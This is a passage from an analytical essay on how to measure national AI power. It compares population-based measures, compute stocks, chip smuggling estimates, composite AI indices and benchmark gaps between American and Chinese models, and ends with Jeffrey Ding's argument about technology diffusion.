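The number of workers still matters for AI itself. Clancy and Naugle describe a very large pyramid of skilled workers, with the few people who can train frontier models at the tip. Below them are the workers who run the models for users, maintain the data centres and fit AI into industry and national security.

There is also no agreed way to count digital workers. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) begins its simulation with 149.5 million "AI agents" in China and 44.5 million in the United States. The Chinese figure is 230 million users of generative AI multiplied by 65%, the share of survey respondents who said their organisations regularly used the technology. The American figure is the workforce multiplied by 28%, the share of employees who had used generative AI at work. Both figures are counts of people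 rather than AI agents, and the two groups of people are defined differently.

*Beyond headcount and human capital* adjusts the number of people instead. Its formula for the Effective Cognitive Population (ECP) is

$$\text{ECP} = N \times H \times (1 + A \times C)$$

*N* is population. *H* is the lifetime productivity that a child born today can expect, where 1 means full potential, and comes from the World Bank's Human Capital Index Plus. *A* is AI opportunity, the average of a country's scores for digital infrastructure and innovation. *C* is its score for regulation and ethics. *A* and *C* come from the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index for 2023 and run from 0 to 1, so together they can at most double a country's total. A country of 300 million people with *H* at 0.6 and both *A* and *C* at 0.75 has an ECP of about 281 million.

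The author, Kwan Soo Shin, tested the measure on 144 countries by predicting each one's 2024 GDP from the others. Predictions based on headcount alone were typically off by a factor of about 3.1, compared with 2.1 for headcount adjusted for human capital and 1.9 for ECP. The AI terms therefore improve the predictions only slightly, and they move the median country only two places in the ranking. They are also much higher in rich countries, so they may partly measure wealth.

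Multiplying *A* by *C* means good infrastructure adds little to the score without good governance. Shin found no statistical evidence that the two reinforce each other, and defends the multiplication only as a rule for planners. Shin also concedes that the data cover a single period, that *H* describes newborns rather than current workers, and that a score for regulation and ethics is a weak measure of how well firms reorganise their work.

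The choice of test is a bigger problem for measuring an AI advantage. A measure validated by how well it tracks GDP is unlikely to reveal strength that GDP misses. ECP also has no term for chips or models, so a state could acquire the best model without any change in its score. Measures of preparedness can also fail to predict performance. Shin cites a reassessment of the Global Health Security Index, which found that countries rated better prepared had higher death rates early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

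If the two $30 trillion states had equal values of *H*, *A* and *C*, ECP would put the larger one ahead by 4.7 to 1, the exact reverse of Beckley's proxy. Power transition theory comes out in between. It holds that war between great powers is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state, and its scholars usually build power from three factors:

$$\text{Power} = \text{population} \times \text{output per person} \times \text{political capacity}$$

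The first two multiply to GDP, so the two states are equal if they have the same political capacity. Political capacity is a government's ability to draw resources from its society. Scholars often estimate it by comparing the taxes a government collects with the amount they would expect given its economy.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory suits AI because a general-purpose technology acts on all these inputs rather than adding one more capability to a list. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements. Still, the formula can account for effects that both GDP and Beckley's proxy leave out. If AI raised a government's political capacity by 10%, the country's power would rise by 10% even if GDP stayed the same, and if mass unemployment weakened the government, the country's power could fall while GDP grew. But the formula can't account for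 a model that breaks a rival's codes, because this requires no more people, output or taxes.

### When net accounting does better

A complete balance sheet would account for AI better than GDP or CINC does. It would subtract the costs of replacing worn-out chips and guarding data centres, and add the savings from longer-lasting machines and from needing fewer police. Nobody has compiled one. Statisticians publish only the part called NDP, which subtracts little more than depreciation.

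Beckley's proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, is no better than GDP when AI adds strength without adding output. When AI does add output, the proxy squares the proportional gain, assuming population is unchanged. This improves on GDP only if income from AI helps a state get more power from each dollar, as income from industry seems to have done. That is plausible for a state that uses AI throughout its economy and armed forces, but doubtful for one that mostly rents out data centres.

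Even a correct figure for net resources would measure only what a state could use. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to apply it. Beckley himself told Tufts Now (2026) that difficulty turning latent power into hard assets on the ground is a major weakness. The million people whom AI released from surveillance work count as a net resource from the day they leave, but they add nothing to the state's strength abroad until someone trains them for other work.

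## Compute stocks as a measure of power

AI systems run on chips, so an analyst looking for an AI advantage could count chips and ignore steel, soldiers and GDP. A country's compute stock is the total processing capacity it hosts, owns or controls at a given time. Because chips are physical objects, they are much easier to measure than a country's aptitude for innovation. A state also needs chips both to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it.

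In *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, the think tank IAPS compares compute to oil and steelmaking capacity in the last century. Compute is scarce, concentrated in a few places and possible to control. Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the market for AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. This concentration lets the United States restrict who can buy the chips. It also makes compute easier for analysts to count than good AI researchers, because only a handful of companies design the chips and most of them report their revenue to shareholders.

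### Units

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They measure speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A petaFLOPS is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, an exaFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup>, and a zettaFLOPS is 10<sup>21</sup>.

A figure in FLOPS means little without the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. For example, the Chinese government aimed to have 300 exaFLOPS of national computing capacity in 2025, as Hanso (2025) reports in *More Than Meets the AI*. That target is for 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so meeting the target would take around 4.5 million of them. But AI developers mostly use shorter numbers, and an H100 is about 30 times faster with 8-bit numbers. A reader who assumed the target meant 8-bit operations would think about 150,000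 chips were enough.

The H100 equivalents (H100e) that Epoch AI uses deal with this by comparing chips mostly on 8-bit operations:

$$\text{H100e} = \sum_j n_j \times \frac{r_j}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of chips of type *j* and $r_j$ is the peak number of 8-bit operations each can do per second. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate.

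Even specialists can get different totals for the same chips. The supplement to Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty and National Power* lists an H100 at 4 petaFLOPS, which is Nvidia's figure for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the multiplications. Epoch AI's definition doesn't allow for skipping, so it puts an H100 at about 2. The world's AI chips therefore have twice as many zettaFLOPS by the first convention as by the second. This does no harm unless someone compares one country's total under the first convention with another's under the second.

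### Counting the chips

Most estimates start from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. It draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026.

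The total grows so fast that estimates soon go out of date. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a year-old estimate misses about 70% of the current stock. Growth may have slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that pace, a year-old estimate would still miss 60% of it.

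Chips also appear in sales records before anyone uses them. Chip companies book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The finished servers then have to reach a data centre, and installing them can take weeks or months more.

Epoch AI expresses its uncertainty by running its model many times with different plausible inputs and reporting the median and the 5th to 95th percentile range. These ranges are useful, but they cover only the sources of uncertainty that Epoch AI thought to include.

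A second method is to estimate compute site by site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts, based on satellite images, the cooling equipment visible in them, company disclosures, and what is known about the chips available to Huawei. The method works best for very large sites and covers only a minority of the world's compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because these include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

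Cooling equipment shows how much electrical power a site uses, but power is a poor guide to compute unless one also knows which chips the site has. The supplement to Clancy and Naugle's paper lists large data centres, using data from Epoch AI. In that list, Alibaba's Zhangbei site draws 474 megawatts and has about 168,000 H100 equivalents, while the Colossus 2 site in Memphis draws 279 megawatts and has about 281,000. Ranking the two by power would put Zhangbei well ahead, although it has only 60% as much compute.

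### National shares

A third method uses customs records to trace where chips go. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so analysts can follow them from there. Using these records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *US Holds Over 70% of Global AI Compute* (Ho, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on the same work, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

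China's share of AI chips is about 18%, which is higher than its share of compute. The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere.

Index.vn and DigitalToday also attribute an older pair of figures to Epoch AI, an American share of about 75% and a Chinese share of about 10%, which DigitalToday dates to 2025. The American figure is correct, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also gives about 75% for 2025. The Chinese figure appears to be a mistake, because IAPS cites Epoch AI's 2025 estimate as 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. The data came from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers known machines by location. The press reports appeared in the same week as newer Epoch AI estimates, so their writers may have mixed the two sets of figures.

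| Estimate | What it counts | US share (%) | China's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2025, as IAPS cites it | Compute in known clusters | 75 | 15 |
| Epoch AI 2025, as the press cites it | Compute | 75 | 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute since 2022, from customs and production data | 72 | 10 |
| The same work, as Ho reports it | Number of chips | – | 18 |

The 15% and the newer 10% come from methods that differ too much to compare, so the apparent loss of a third in a year does not show that China's share fell, though it may have.

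The unit of measurement also affects the result. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data on chip ownership, measured in gigawatts, and finds a Chinese share of about 11%. Measuring in gigawatts gives less efficient chips a larger share, because they need more power for the same work.

Ownership is also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and DigitalToday reports that all of China has about as much compute as Oracle. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, so China cannot close the gap soon with its own chips.

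Careless use of such data can produce absurd rankings. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States 39.7 million H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's total for the whole world in January 2026. The United Arab Emirates comes second with 23.1 million, and China seventh with 400,000. The ranking probably adds planned data centres to existing ones. The Gulf states have announced enormous projects, while Chinese companies disclose few of theirs.

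### Proposals for a national measure

Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley have proposed a measure called Gross Domestic Intelligence (GDI), meant to capture a country's access to AI chips, networking equipment and data centres. Index.vn quotes them as telling clients that "Investors may soon use GDI as a national-resource metric." In two press accounts of GDI, the figures are Epoch AI's compute shares, so for now GDI is mostly a new name for the compute stock. The name is misleading, since a count of hardware doesn't measure how intelligent the software is.

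The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* is broader. It recommends that governments consider capacity (how much compute is available and how much of it is in use), effectiveness (including skilled people and access) and resilience (including security and sovereignty). The OECD wrote it to help governments plan for their own needs, and it does not combine the three into a score. The OECD also reported that no country had sufficient data on its own AI compute. Outsiders' estimates of a country's compute may therefore be about as good as those of most governments.

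Some scholars of international security have built four indices of states' AI infrastructure and potential. The indices combine information on data centres with energy production, energy efficiency, wealth, defence resources and cyber security. Energy is a sensible addition because a new data centre can take a year or two to build, while new generating capacity takes about four years. But wealth and military spending are among the measures that counting chips was supposed to improve on. The scholars describe the indices as exploratory and did not test whether they predict changes in the balance of power.

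Clancy and Naugle propose four numbers, which they keep separate so that they don't have to decide how many zettaFLOPS a frontier model is worth. The first is the compute a nation can use to run AI agents, in zettaFLOPS. The other three count its frontier models: those in the newest generation, in the last three generations, and in all generations together. These counts require a definition of a generation, and in the supplement Clancy and Naugle call their assumption of five frontier models per generation arbitrary.

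They also calculate how much of a nation's AI power is its own:

$$\text{sovereign share} = \frac{\text{sovereign zettaFLOPS}}{\text{total zettaFLOPS}}$$

A state that uses 2 zettaFLOPS and rents 0.5 of them from a foreign supplier has a sovereign share of 0.75. The sovereign share improves on a plain total because the supplier could cut the state off. Clancy and Naugle call the measures notional and have not yet calculated them for actual countries.

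### Hosted, owned or controlled

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese developer. The chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by use. Who controls them is less clear. The US government could order the company to end the contract, and Malaysia could cut off the electricity, but by then the Chinese developer might have finished training its model and copied it to China.

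Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of compute by owner and by user. *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company, so it shows OpenAI and Anthropic owning very little of what they use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute used by five of the leading developers. A country can own more compute than it uses, or use more than it owns. American companies own many data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent compute abroad that is neither located in China nor owned by Chinese companies.

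Counting by headquarters and by territory also gives different results for the rest of the supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions, but only one is in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, and Vietnamese companies hold one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to establish government control.

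Governments own very little AI compute. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. But Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of these projects. Epoch AI's "China" category also means companies in mainland China, not the Chinese state.

Smuggling makes estimates of China's compute much less certain. Every chip smuggled into China and sold there must be diverted from the legal supply chain and then resold, so Epoch AI estimates the total twice, once from reports of diversion and once from evidence of resale. The two results overlap substantially. The median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

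China's share of world compute depends on the estimate of smuggled chips. If the 660,000 smuggled H100e are a third of China's total, the country had about 2 million H100e, or 13% of a world stock of 15 million. Leaving out smuggled chips reduces its share to about 9%. Using the low and high ends of the smuggling estimate instead gives shares of 11% and almost 20%.

Other evidence suggests that smuggling is common. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, warns that the true number of diverted chips is almost certainly higher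 than the number it found in public records.

Chips can also sit unused in a warehouse. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would have added about 30% to China's stock at the end of 2025. Beijing could have quickly made them available for use by approving the imports.

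### Effective compute

Effective compute is compute adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms and for how fully the chips are used. For a measure of national power, it makes sense to add a factor for how much of the compute the state can direct:

$$E = C \times u \times e \times s$$

*C* is peak capacity, *u* is utilisation (the share of that capacity in use), *e* is algorithmic efficiency, and *s* is the share available to the state. An efficiency of 2 means the same result takes half as much compute.

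Suppose A has five times as many chips as B and its algorithms are twice as efficient, but A uses only 50% of its capacity, while B uses 80%.

| | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stock (million H100e) | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| Utilisation | 50% | 80% | |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2 | 1 | |
| **Effective compute** | **10** | **1.6** | **6.25 to 1** |
| Effective compute if half of A's is committed to private customers | 5 | 1.6 | 3.1 to 1 |

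A's lead is larger than the chip count suggests if all its compute is available, and smaller if half of it is not. (The last row assumes that B's government can direct everything in B.)

Utilisation is the most ambiguous of these factors, because idle chips are also a reserve. A has much more room to expand than B. If A raised its utilisation to 80% in a crisis and also took over the private half, its advantage would be 10 to 1.

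Low utilisation can mean that many people are using a country's AI. The supplement to Clancy and Naugle's paper assumes that chips run at 80% when training models and 40% when serving users, because their demand rises and falls. On those assumptions, A would use a quarter of its capacity for training, while B would use all of its capacity for training and have no users.

How much AI output a state gets from its stock of chips depends on how it splits them between training models and running them. In Epoch AI's simplified relation, output is proportional to running compute times training compute, if the exponent *c* is 1. A state that divides its chips equally between the two then gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of output. A state with the same stock that puts 90% into training gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 units, or just over a third as much.

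Real chips also fall far short of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The supplement gives a range of 1–30% for the fraction of theoretical compute that a system delivers, and assumes 10%. One petaFLOPS of capacity for serving users then comes to 0.4 after utilisation and 0.04 after the memory losses. (The supplement's own example stops at 0.4, which looks like a slip.)

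Losses distort the ratio only if they affect one state more than the other, and they are probably larger for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes these chips' software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years. An H100e of Huawei chips is therefore likely to be worth less than an H100e of Nvidia chips.

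Effective compute is the better concept, but it is much harder to measure because companies rarely publish their utilisation and they guard their best algorithms. If the ratio for each of the four factors were off by a factor of 1.2, all in the same direction, an estimate of 3.1 to 1 could reflect a true ratio as low as 1.5 or as high as 6.5. A published chip count is cruder but has fewer sources of error.

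### Compute as a gross indicator

Beckley's criticism of GDP also applies to compute stocks. They measure how much compute a country has without subtracting what it needs to keep its AI running, serve its population and protect its data centres.

Production costs include electricity, cooling and the replacement of chips, which lose value quickly. The compute that a society uses every day is the equivalent of welfare costs. Epoch AI lists the main uses at the largest American companies as renting compute to customers, running their own AI laboratories, and improving products such as search and advertising, but it can't say which is largest. It also concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers of frontier models, so a good deal of the compute behind America's lead may be used to select advertisements.

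Security costs in the Gulf have risen since the war between the United States and Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the region rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. Companies there may also have to fortify data centres and build spare ones.

Deducting the compute that each state's economy needs could reverse a ranking. Suppose one state has 10 million H100e and its economy needs 8 million, while another has 4 million and its economy needs 1 million. The first has 2.5 times as much compute, but it has only 2 million H100e to spare, while the second has 3 million.

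Unlike food, though, chips can often be moved from advertising to military planning within days. Stopping the advertising would do little harm, but a country whose hospitals, banks and power grid relied on AI would hurt itself by taking their chips. So the compute a state can spare depends on how serious the emergency is and whether the companies that own the chips cooperate.

### The argument for compute as the best single number

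If a government had to compare states' AI by one number, compute would be a reasonable choice. It responds directly to changes in AI, whereas an AI lead hardly changes CINC and may take years to affect GDP. Analysts can update it every quarter, without CINC's long delays. It also measures the capacity to run many copies of a model, which a test of the best model does not.

IAPS points out that training compute and model performance have risen together for over a decade, across several orders of magnitude. The companies that know most about AI also behave as if compute were the bottleneck. OpenAI, for example, spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries.

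If A has five times as many chips as B and both get algorithms that are twice as efficient, A still has five times as much effective compute. The usual objection is that better algorithms make chips less important. In late 2024, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 at about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that developers respond to greater efficiency by training larger models and serving more users, not by buying fewer chips.

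The legal scholar John Villasenor has argued that a shortage of compute helps China by forcing its companies to be efficient. IAPS accepts that they have become more efficient but doubts that having less compute is an advantage overall. If it were, companies would be selling their chips, and poorly equipped universities would be making more of the breakthroughs. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that a fivefold lead in chips gives a fivefold lead in anything else.

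A compute stock also shows only what a state has at one moment, and how fast the state can add to it may matter more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and a German and an American data centre are approved on the same day, the world will have about six times as much compute when the German one opens as it had when the American one opened. Analysts would do well to report building times alongside the stock.

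All of this supports the link between compute and AI. The link between compute and getting one's way with other states is still untested.

### Efficient algorithms, copied models and attacks

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but its leading models are only six to nine months ahead, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Emberson found, compute takes about 20 months to grow sevenfold. If compute alone determined model quality, the American lead might be about that long. It seems that either Chinese developers make up more than half of that gap by other means, or American companies use much of their extra compute to serve customers instead of to build better models.

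IAPS's reply about efficiency holds when both states have the same algorithms, but it fails if B, the state with fewer chips, keeps an improvement secret. It is also weaker for tasks that need a fixed level of skill. Once B's model can find the flaws in a particular piece of military software, A gains little from being able to find them five times over. For tasks without such a limit, like designing better weapons or attacking thousands of systems at once, more compute keeps helping.

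China may also be competing on things other than compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI", but finds that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical products. If those are the right priorities, a compute ranking would overrate the American lead.

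A state can gain power from a model without the compute needed to train it, either by stealing the weights or by downloading an open-weight model. It still needs chips to run the model, so copying helps most with tasks that need little compute. With a few hundred chips, a state could use a stolen model to search for flaws in one important system, but not to automate an economy.

Compute in one country can also help spread another country's models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also runs Chinese models. American companies earn money from this, and Washington might be able to stop it. But if a country gains influence when people use its models, those chips add to China's influence while counting towards America's compute stock. Anthropic, a competitor of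 the Chinese developers with an interest in the matter, warns that American compute could even help authoritarian states overtake the United States.

Data centres are also large, fixed and hard to hide. During the war an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre, and Iran's military publicly threatened others, including OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that adversaries will focus more on them as the industry expands. The ten American sites in the list that Clancy and Naugle's supplement uses have about 2.8 million H100e in total, roughly a quarter of all American compute at the start of 2026. An enemy could therefore do a great deal of damage by hitting only a few targets. If it hit the power supply instead, the chips would stop running but survive, so the compute stock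 would not fall.

These weaknesses compound. In the worked example, A has 3.1 times B's effective compute after accounting for private commitments. If B copies A's algorithms, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1, and if B also disables a third of A's data centres, to about 1.04 to 1.

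## AI rankings, model tests and assessment by domain

A chip count leaves out how good a country's models are and whether its firms and ministries use them. Several organisations publish rankings that try to cover all of this by combining compute with research, money, skills and policy. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine of these rankings.

### How the rankings work

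Stanford University publishes the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, whose method Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, set out in full. They collected 42 indicators for 36 countries and sorted them into eight groups, or pillars. They put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here *x* is the country's figure, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest figures of any country. The leading country therefore gets 100 however far ahead it is.

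Four senior members of the team then gave every pillar and indicator a weight between 0 and 10, and the tool uses the median for each. An indicator's share of the total is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight.

| Indicator | Share of the total score (%) |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer capacity | 4.6 |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4 |
| Internet speed | 3.7 |
| Number of notable AI models | 3.7 |
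| Private investment in AI | 3.6 |
| Tone of social media posts about AI | 2.2 |

Publishing a strategy document can add more to a country's score than producing the most notable models in the world. The weights partly reflect data quality. Fattorini and colleagues considered education important but gave it a low weight because the figures covered some countries poorly. They also acknowledge that they lack data on data centres.

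A breakthrough would barely change the tool's scores. In 2023 the United States produced 61 notable models and China 15. If an American company had produced one more, far better than all the others, the American score for that indicator would have stayed at 100. Assuming some country had no notable models, China's score for the indicator would have dropped from 24.6 to 24.2, and its total score by about 0.015 points.

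For 2023 the tool gave the United States 70.06 points, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. After adjusting for population, Luxembourg ranked first with 46.84, Singapore second and the United States third with 27.29. Even without that adjustment, Luxembourg almost matched China on the tool's measure of economic competitiveness, because that measure includes several rates, such as the share of workers with AI skills.

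*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extends the data to 2024 and uses fewer indicators. The United States scores 78.6 and China 36.95, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*. The gap has widened from 30 points to 42, but the change in indicators may explain some of the increase.

Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which the *Observer* newspaper now publishes, has seven components. In 2023 the weights were 26% for research, 24% for commercial ventures, 15% for talent, 14% for software development, 11% for infrastructure, 6% for operating environment and 4% for government strategy. About three quarters of the overall score measures scale and one quarter measures intensity, meaning a country's AI relative to its population and economy, according to Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy*. Weighting scale so heavily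 favours large countries. The latest edition covers 93 countries, and Taiwan News reports that the United States, China and Singapore lead it.

In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) tested how much the 2023 ranking depended on the weights. Moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap places. They then drew all seven weights at random many times and ranked each country above those it usually outscored. The United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh, and Israel and Switzerland dropped out of the top ten. The United States and China stayed first and second throughout.

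The index's scores for research closely follow those for development and commercial ventures, with correlations of about 0.85. The index therefore counts much of the same strength three times, and these three categories together make up 64% of the score.

The Stanford and Tortoise rankings agree fairly well, but most AI rankings don't. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven rankings and found an average correlation of 0.33. The United States' position varies by four places across them, while China's varies by 31 because it does well on research and badly on governance. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index", for instance by publishing glossy strategies.

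A country's place in an AI ranking can depend heavily on what the ranking measures and how it weights each component. *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), from the trade publication Fierce Network, puts China first with 96.0 points and the United States tenth with 88.7. It gives equal weight to governance, utilities, connectivity, AI and compute, the use of AI in production, and control over critical systems. The United States rises to third if AI and compute get more weight and drops to eleventh if physical infrastructure does.

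I would not rely on the exact order, because France, the United States and Norway are within 0.3 points of one another and some of the scores are judgements. The measure of use also gives a lot of weight to industrial robots, many of which follow fixed programs and contain little AI. But the ranking does at least try to measure use. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the percentage of businesses that use AI, but left it out because the surveys covered too few countries.

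### The gap between American and Chinese models

Testing the models themselves is a more direct approach. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The method estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, so that a model's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

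By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests, estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). In its newer *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that this Chinese model, released in June, was similar in overall capabilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and in cyber capabilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That implies a gap of about six months overall and four in cyber.

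Months are difficult to convert into ECI points. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six months should equal about 7 points and eight months about 9. But when Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models since January 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and only four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The frontier may have sped up in 2026, or the timing of releases may have distorted the result.

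In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 explains how release dates can affect estimates of China's lag. Suppose American companies release a model that scores 140 in January and one that scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in December. China is 11 months behind measured from the January model, but five months behind measured from the July model. A straight line between the two American models passes 145 in April, which gives a lag of eight months. All three estimates use the same test scores. scaling01 prefers fitting a line, which seems sensible.

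Percentages can make the gap look smaller still. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. The previous year's edition based such comparisons on ratings from users, who vote for the better of two answers. On that kind of scale, a model with 1,500 points leads one with 1,460 by 2.7%, and users prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the lead to 1.6%, even though users would prefer the leader's answer just as often.

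Epoch AI and CAISI both find a difference of several months, so it is probably real, but it is much less clear how much a state gains from it.

### What test scores leave out

Benchmarks become less useful for telling models apart as the models improve. If *a* is 0.15 in the formula above and one model leads another by 8 points, the stronger model scores 77% on a benchmark where the weaker one scores 50%. On an easier benchmark where the weaker model scores 95%, the stronger one scores 98.4%, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. Developers may also have trained their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

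Small differences near the top of a scale can matter a great deal. If a task has 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 96% of the time succeeds in 13% of attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds in 36%.

A score also doesn't depend on how many copies of the model a country can run. The United States has seven times as much compute as China, so the two would be far from equal even if their models were equally good. The United States can also run GLM-5.2 because it is open-weight, while the developers of the best closed American models choose who can use them.

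The largest omission may be models that nobody outside their developer can test. CAISI compares publicly released models. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

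No public comparison could have included that model's scores before the announcement. Outsiders learned what it could do in mathematics because OpenAI chose to publish, and they still could not test it on anything else.

Unreleased models could make the true gap larger or smaller than the measured one. Suppose released Chinese models trail released American ones by eight months. If American companies' internal models are six months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' internal models are two months ahead of theirs, the real gap is 12 months. If those two leads are swapped, the real gap is four months. Rivals who have to guess the real gap may make dangerous mistakes.

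### Ding's case for diffusion

Who puts the technology to use may matter more than any of this. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that diffusion decides which states gain from a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, such as electricity. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a country's economy and armed forces until it is in ordinary use.

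Ding argues that a country that is second to invent a general-purpose technology can still gain the most from it by adopting it more widely, because the benefits take decades to arrive and come from many sectors at once. Wide adoption requires many ordinary engineers, as well as a few brilliant ones, and close links between universities and industry. An older view, which Ding thinks fits general-purpose technologies badly, holds that a state rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, which makes it most important to invent first and keep the profits.

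His evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. He attributes Britain's early lead less to cotton mills than to the spread of iron machinery through many trades and to the mechanics who could build and repair it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy after American manufacturers in one industry after another adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts.

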